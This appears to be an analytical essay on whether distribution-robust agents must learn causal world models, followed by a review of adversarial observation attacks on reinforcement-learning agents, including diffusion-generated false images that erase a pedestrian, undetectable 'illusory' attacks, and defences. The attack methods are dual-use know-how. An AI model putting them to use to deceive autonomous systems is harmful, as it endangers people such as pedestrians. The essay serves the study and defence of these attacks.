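The environment is a set of variables that influence one another. The agent observes some of them, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The regret of a policy is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible:

regret = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

A shift is an intervention on the environment. The theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable based only on its own value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or turning every yes into a no. It also uses mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another otherwise. The agent must keep its regret below some limit δ under all these shifts, without retraining.

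The theorem makes several further assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility. This holds for classifying images but not for most reinforcement learning.
- No single policy is best under every distribution of the variables.
- The list of variables includes every common cause of any two of them, though the agent need not observe them all.
- Whoever recovers the model knows the list of variables and the utility function.
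- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, if the weather changes how variable a journey time is but not its average, an agent that maximises average utility has no reason to react to the weather, so its choices reveal nothing about it.

The choices of an optimal agent then determine the causal graph over the ancestors of the utility, along with every probability in it. If the agent has a small regret δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

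### How a change of action reveals a probability

Suppose a car has to choose its speed before the road comes into view. It receives a reward of 1 for driving fast in light traffic or slowly in heavy traffic, and 0 otherwise. The two variables are the time (day or night) and the traffic (light or heavy). An experimenter doesn't know how these variables are related, but can tell the car about any shift and see which speed it chooses.

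The car drives fast if the experimenter says that it is night, and slowly if the experimenter says that someone has filled the road with traffic. The experimenter then describes mixtures of these two shifts, in which the first happens with probability q and the second otherwise. Let p be the probability of light traffic at night. Driving fast earns qp on average and driving slowly earns 1 − qp, so they are equally good when q = 1/(2p). A car that changes its speed at q = 5/7 must therefore be acting as if p were 0.7.

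| With probability q | Otherwise | Speed changes at | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Heavy traffic | q = 5/7 | Traffic is light on 70% of nights |
| Day | Light traffic | q = 5/9 | Traffic is light on 10% of days |
| No shift | Light traffic | q = 5/6 | Traffic is light 40% of the time overall |

The first two probabilities come from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). The paper defines the reward as the logical AND of the decision and the variable, but its calculation only works if the agent is rewarded when the two match, as it is here.

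Setting the hour changes the chance of light traffic, so the graph must have an arrow from hour to traffic. The third row then shows that the probability of night is 50%, because 70% and 10% average to 40% only if night and day are equally likely. The general proof also works backwards, from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes.

A car with some regret may change its speed slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.05, it can change speed anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, which puts the estimate of p between 67% and 74%. If δ is 0.5 or more, we can't infer p from the car's choices, because even a car that chose its speed by tossing a coin would stay within the limit. It would earn 0.5 on average under any shift, and no policy can earn more than 1, so its regret would never exceed 0.5.

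### The synthetic experiment

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agent used the true model to make the best decision, but chose at random whenever the regret limit allowed either decision. When the limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure still found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

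The experiment shows that the procedure tolerates fairly large regret, at least in very small environments. It doesn't show how often trained agents keep their regret within such a limit, because the simulated agent was built to do so.

### Actions that change the environment

A car that joins a busy lane changes the traffic, which breaks the first assumption. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without that assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan proved a version that does. Their algorithm recovers the causes of every variable except those that the decision directly affects. It requires an optimal agent and an experimenter who already knows which variables are directly connected to the decision. Their later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), applies the result to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only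 part of the state. The theorem's link to reinforcement learning therefore depends more on this extension than on the original proof.

### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent sees the full state, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

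The proof again looks for the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot sometimes slips when it crosses a wet floor. The experimenter asks it to cross 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, slipping at most r times or slipping more than r times. The robot's first action signals its choice. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it slips on 30% of crossings, its choice changes when r reaches about 30, so the experimenter can estimate the probability of slipping by varying r and seeing where the choice changes.

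For a transition with probability P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n at 101 and δ at 0.1, the error limit is 7.5 percentage points for a transition that happens half the time. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the limit is 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself, so even a capable agent may know nothing about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need such a model, because it can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely that is.

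Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell at roughly the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn its environment, but the model that can be recovered from it is less accurate.

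The model in this second theorem is weaker than the causal model in the first. It gives the probability of each next state, which is enough to plan for any goal, but it does not specify which of two variables at the same moment, such as traffic and noise on a street, causes the other. An agent needs to know which of them causes the other only if someone intervenes on one, for instance by playing recorded traffic noise. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

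### What the agent is told about each shift

In the first theorem, the agent receives an exact description of every shift, including the probabilities in a mixture. A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that this is unnatural because a real agent has to work out what has changed from its senses. One of the paper's authors agreed in a comment, but added that adapting to a shift without being told about it is strictly harder. An agent that can do this could also be given the description and ignore it, so the theorem still applies.

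The reply is correct, but perhaps few agents meet its condition. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for the actual shift. In the speed example, the car observes nothing before it chooses. If nobody tells it whether the road is full or empty, no policy can guarantee a regret below 0.5, however accurate its model of traffic is. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what such a car must have learned.

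### False observations as shifts

Richens and Everitt list noisy inputs and adversarial attacks among the shifts that interventions can represent. In the driving graph, a fault or an attack is an intervention on the traffic reading. To keep regret low under such shifts, the agent must encode how reliably the reading follows the traffic, so the recovered model includes the sensor.

But the agent in the theorem also knows about these faults. If it learns that someone has reversed the reading, it can reverse it back. An attacker wouldn't tell it about the reversal, and without that information a car can't safely follow the reading. Local interventions also don't cover some attacks, such as one that falsifies the traffic reading only at night, because the change depends on a second variable.

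The proof also requires the agent to do well when some of its inputs are hidden. Richens and Everitt count hiding an input as a local intervention, but the LessWrong post argues that it isn't one. Fixing a variable at a constant would also change everything the variable affects, while hiding it changes only what the agent sees.

### How many shifts the proof needs

The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and they can produce any distribution of the variables. The recovery procedure uses only some of them. It measures the probabilities of each variable for every setting of the others, so with ten binary variables it may have to find 5,120 points at which the agent changes its action.

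No real agent has been shown to be robust to so many shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they leave the proof to future work.

### A model that the agent may not use

The LessWrong post also objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that one can reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices, not that the agent stores the graph in a separate component and consults it. The reconstructed graph also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Asking one person about salt intake and blood pressure, and then about diet and life expectancy, would produce two different graphs, and neither would necessarily match how that person thinks.

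Richens and Everitt's formal claim is narrower than their title suggests. They call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has one can work out the other. A huge table listing the best action for every shift would meet this definition. The 2025 paper states that its theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

Even so, the result establishes more than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. That theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and even a controller that always takes the same action is such a function.

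### Necessary knowledge and sufficient knowledge

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model and a description of the shift are enough to calculate a policy with low regret. Causal knowledge is therefore necessary in their setting, but it is sufficient only if the agent also knows the shift and uses the model correctly.

The theorem doesn't show that adding a causal module makes an agent robust. The module may learn the wrong graph, the policy may not use it, or the agent may fail to detect a shift. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds such a module to several models that predict how a scene will change, and reports that they generalise better than models without it. This is evidence that the module helps on those tests, but the theorem doesn't strengthen that evidence. The theorem holds for any architecture, so a robust agent without a causal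 module must also encode a causal model.

A module also can't separate brightness from traffic if the two always coincide in the training data. By the theorem, no method that learns from such data alone can guarantee low regret under interventions on both. That guarantee would require further assumptions or data from interventions.

An agent can also be robust to one narrow family of perturbations without encoding a causal model. Suppose a car's sensor counts about 10 cars on a quiet road and 40 on a busy one, and the car slows down whenever the count is above 25. The car will choose the right speed as long as the error is below 15, without encoding anything about why roads get busy. A policy trained to withstand norm-bounded perturbations likewise doesn't need a causal model.

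A car that sees the true traffic doesn't need a model of what causes traffic, because slowing down in heavy traffic is always best. The theorem's second assumption excludes this case. The theorem applies when the agent has to act on something it can't see directly and must infer from other variables whose relations may change.

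## A diffusion attack that changes what the observation means

An agent can adapt to a false sensor reading if someone tells it the reading is false, but an attacker will try to keep it from finding out. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack that replaces the agent's view with a realistic image of a different situation. In the main example, a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian ahead. One version, SHIFT-O, removes the pedestrian from the image. The other, SHIFT-I, shows a plausible but false course of events in which the car has already passed the crossing. In both cases the car drives on and hits the pedestrian.

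A diffusion model generates the false images, and the attack steers it towards images that make the policy act badly. The attacker in these experiments knows the policy and its defences, and sees the true state at every step.

### Changing pixels and changing meaning

Sun and colleagues argue that recent defences worked partly because norm-bounded attacks rarely change the meaning of an image. These attacks alter many pixels slightly but leave objects such as cars and pedestrians in place, so diffusion-based cleaning can recover the scene. In Pong, a norm-bounded attack lowered a PPO agent's score from 21 to −21, but the agent scored 20.8 when DMBP, a diffusion-based defence, cleaned its observations. With the same defence in place, SHIFT-O lowered the score to −12.3 and SHIFT-I to −20.0.

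Their definition of a change in meaning uses valid states, the states an agent could reach by following some policy. A false image changes the meaning if the valid state closest to it is not the true one. If an attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a pedestrian, the closest valid state is still the original scene, but if the attacker paints the pedestrian out, the closest valid state is an empty crossing. Cleaning the image then doesn't help, because it moves it towards the empty crossing.

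### Realistic, history-aligned and trajectory-faithful observations

Three further definitions describe how hard a false observation is to notice:

- It is realistic if it lies within a small distance of some valid state.
- It is history-aligned if its closest valid state could follow from the last few observations the agent received.
- A series of observations is trajectory-faithful if its total distance from the true states over the last few steps is small.

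| Attack | Changes the meaning | History-aligned | Trajectory-faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small norm-bounded change | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

SHIFT-O keeps most of the scene, but a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago may suddenly vanish. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps by continuing the false sequence it has already shown, but that sequence can drift far from the real scene. Sun and colleagues call this a trilemma because each existing attack achieves only two of the three properties. They leave open whether an attack could achieve all three.

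History alignment is a weak requirement because the next observation only has to be possible. A sequence of observations can meet this requirement at every step and still be improbable enough to raise suspicion, as a hundred heads in a row would in a series of coin flips.

### Results by environment and defence

The table gives the average score under SHIFT-O and then SHIFT-I, with the attack applied at every step. Without an attack, the undefended DQN scored 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway (a road-crossing game), 75.4 in Doom (a shooting game) and 40.3 in AirSim (a driving simulator).

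| Defence | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.0, −21.0 | 1.2, 12.2 | −354, −318 | 9.8, 6.2 |
| Smoothing penalty | −21.0, −20.8 | 19.4, 19.4 | −375, −337 | 5.4, 3.7 |
| WocaR | −21.0, −21.0 | 20.2, 20.2 | −300, −310 | 5.2, 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8, −21.0 | 10.2, 15.0 | −335, −336 | 0.9, 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6, −21.0 | 21.8, 10.6 | −116, −303 | 18.8, 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0, −20.6 | 22.0, 19.2 | −185, −302 | 20.8, 6.2 |

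Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT cut reward by more than 50% and broke every defence. Most of the table supports this, but in Freeway, agents defended by the smoothing penalty and WocaR scored at most 43% and 41% below the undefended agent's normal score. The main results don't include each defended agent's score without an attack, so the defence itself may have caused some of the loss.

SHIFT-O did much less harm when it could attack only a quarter of the steps. With DMBP, the agent then scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in Doom. SHIFT-I remained effective in a similar test, lowering the Doom score to −256, but the tests differ in what the agent sees between attacks. SHIFT-I keeps showing false images that are consistent with its earlier ones, while SHIFT-O lets the agent see the true state.

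SHIFT also evaded the three detectors that Sun and colleagues tried. Two looked for unusually large changes between consecutive Freeway images and missed both versions of the attack. The third recognised over 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated images but less than 5% of SHIFT's. None of them was trained on SHIFT images, so a detector built for this attack might do better. The evidence that the images look realistic is also weaker than it seems, because the realism score comes from the same kind of anomaly detector that the attack uses to refine its images. All the images were small and grey (84 × 84 pixels), and detailed colour video would be harder to fake.

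### Why ignoring spurious features does not help

None of the five defences uses a causal model, so SHIFT's implications for causal methods are inferred, not tested. The pedestrian is a causal feature, since driving on leads to a collision only if someone is there. When SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian from the image, even a policy that ignores every spurious feature would drive on, just as the traffic policy failed when an attacker flipped its traffic reading.

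Ignoring other cues could even make the car easier to deceive. Another car stopped at the crossing in the next lane is evidence of a pedestrian, and SHIFT-O might leave that car in the image. A policy that responds only to the pedestrian would ignore this evidence.

The argument has limits, because a policy with fewer inputs gives an attacker fewer targets, and painting out a pedestrian convincingly is harder than adding faint noise. Causal knowledge could also help by showing that the false scene breaks a known mechanism.

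### The causal account of adversarial images

Some researchers explain adversarial examples in image classification as a result of spurious features, which might suggest that causal features would prevent attacks in general. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of an image into content, such as an animal's shape, and style, such as its texture. Only the content determines the label:

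style → image ← content → label

The image is a collider on this path, so holding it constant makes style and label correlated. A classifier always works from a given image, so it can learn to use this correlation. An attacker can cause the classifier to make a mistake by adding a faint pattern that changes the relation between style and label.

This account covers only attacks that don't change the content. Zhang, Gong and colleagues assume that adversarial changes don't affect content because people still give the right answer, and they limit their analysis to imperceptible, norm-bounded changes. The account doesn't apply to SHIFT, because removing a pedestrian changes the content.

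Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, study which variables an attacker can change without changing the right answer. They exclude the target and its causes. Their linear example has this graph:

x₁ → y → x₂ ← x₃

If every coefficient and noise variance is 1, the best prediction of y from the other three variables is (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/2. Raising x₂ by 10 then shifts the prediction by 5, although y stays the same. A predictor that uses only x₁, the cause of y, is unaffected.

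The comparison reverses if the attacker falsifies the reading of x₁ and leaves the true x₁ unchanged. An error of 10 in that reading shifts the causal predictor by 10 but the ordinary predictor by only 5, because x₂ and x₃ still carry correct information about y. Cai and colleagues do not consider this case, but it is the one that resembles SHIFT.

*CausAdv* (2024) detects attacks by flagging an image if few or none of the network's internal filters count as causes of its prediction. An image of an empty crossing from SHIFT probably has all the usual features of an empty crossing, so this test would be unlikely to flag it.

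### Causal image defences under strong attacks

Few, if any, published studies test causal reinforcement-learning methods under adaptive attack. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong norm-bounded attacks, here limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and StAdv distorts the image by moving pixels slightly.

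| Defence | Causal? | No attack | AutoAttack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | 93.4 | 70.9 | 2.9 |
| RDC, a diffusion classifier | No | 89.9 | 75.7 | 89.5 |
| CausalAdv, first version | Yes | 83.7 | 8.8 | 75.6 |
| CausalAdv, second version | Yes | 70.2 | 24.4 | 48.6 |
| DICE | Yes | 82.9 | 37.5 | 82.5 |
| CAMA | Yes | 32.2 | 3.4 | 27.5 |
| CausalDiff | Yes | 90.2 | 83.0 | 89.8 |

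A causal design doesn't guarantee robustness, since three of the four causal methods did much worse than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. CausalDiff did best under both attacks. It first cleans the image with a diffusion model, then separates the features that determine the label from the rest and classifies using only the first group. Removing the separation lowered its AutoAttack score to 74.6%, and removing the cleaning lowered it to 69.1%.

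These attacks leave the object in the picture. SHIFT got past diffusion-based cleaning by changing what was in the scene. CausalDiff's separation step would then extract the causal features of the false scene.

### Checks against predicted dynamics

An agent can compare each observation with what it expected to see. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* tested its defence against attackers who tried to deceive the detector, the denoiser and the policy together. Reward fell by at most 28%, on Ant. This is encouraging for defence against attacks that leave visible anomalies.

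Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that leave as little statistical evidence as possible. The attacker minimises the agent's reward subject to

KL(normal observations and actions ‖ those under attack) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily a statistical test can distinguish two distributions. Here ε limits how detectable the change is, not how large it is. If ε is zero, no test of the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing at detecting the attack.

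Suppose pedestrians are present on a third of a car's trips. An attacker who always reversed the truth would show a pedestrian on two-thirds of trips, and the car could detect the change. But the attacker could instead hide every real pedestrian and show a false one on half of the empty trips. The car would then detect a pedestrian on 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of trips, the usual rate, and would never brake for a real one.

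Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, including CartPole and HalfCheetah. A detector that had learned the normal dynamics caught older attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of the two simplest tasks also spotted the older attacks easily. They called videos of illusory attacks suspicious about as often as unattacked videos, although ten people are too few to rule out a small difference.

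An attack that must stay undetectable can do less damage. In a one-step example from the paper, an unrestricted attack lowers the expected return from 1 to 0, while an undetectable one lowers it to 1/6. The undetectable attacks also relied on symmetries in the four tasks, and Sun and colleagues say that the method doesn't scale to images. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent works out its rewards from its observations, whereas an agent that could feel a collision would have evidence that the attacker had not falsified.

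SHIFT-O should be easier to catch, because a pedestrian in the middle of the road can't vanish between two frames. Tracking objects across frames might reveal the attack where the image-change detectors did not. But pedestrians can also disappear from view behind vans, and there would be no jump to detect if the attacker hid the pedestrian from the start.

The check also depends on how the agent encodes its observations. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict how actions will change a scene. An encoder turns the image into a short code, and a predictor works out the next code. They proved that if the encoder gives the same code to images of two different states, and some action has different results in those states, no predictor can be right about both. In their experiments, training the predictor on attacked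 data brought little or no benefit, while retraining the encoder restored most of the lost planning success.

Their attacks were norm-bounded, and such attacks can change the state that a network extracts from an image without changing what a person sees. A better encoder fixes that problem, but it doesn't protect against SHIFT, which changes the state shown in the image itself. An accurate encoder would correctly encode the crossing in SHIFT's image as empty. Their theory excludes attacks of this kind.

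### Independent sensors

A second sensor can reveal the deception if the attacker doesn't control it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could detect SHIFT-I by seeing even one true state before the attack succeeds. Suppose a car receives a trustworthy reading on a random 5% of steps. If the attack needs 20 steps, the chance of at least one such reading in time is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the attack needs only 5 steps, the chance is about 23%.

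Rathbun and colleagues attacked three planning agents with images that made the encoder output the code for a different state. The attack did less harm to Dino WM, which also received the true state directly, than to the other two, which relied on images. They think the extra input is probably why, though the agents also differed in other ways. The extra input didn't protect Dino WM against a cruder attack that pushed the code away from the correct one without targeting a particular state. An accurate second input therefore isn't enough if the agent still gives weight to the false one.

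Two different types of sensor may also share a weakness. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), a paper on physical attacks against cars that combine a camera with a laser scanner. They call for hardware and system-level defences that make observations harder to tamper with.

### Caution under uncertainty

DP-DQN acts cautiously when the true state is uncertain, much as a car might slow down when two sensors disagree, but it doesn't need a second sensor. It uses a diffusion model to generate several possible true states, then acts on a pessimistic estimate of their value. In AirSim, this helped under SHIFT-O, where DP-DQN scored 18.8 and the undefended agent scored 9.8. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN scored 4.8, slightly below the undefended agent's 6.2. Pessimism can't help if the generated states don't include the true one, and a consistent series of false observations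 can cause the model to leave it out.

Caution without any sign of an attack is expensive. Suppose pedestrians are present at 5% of crossings, and a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above about 0.1%. If an attacker hides a share a of all pedestrians, the chance that someone is at a crossing that looks empty is

0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95)

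This exceeds 0.1% once a is above about 2%. A car that expected attacks at that rate would have to brake at every empty crossing.

An attacker can also exploit an agent's caution. In one of the Freeway examples, SHIFT-O slows the agent down by adding a car that isn't there. A cautious driver would be especially easy to stop this way.
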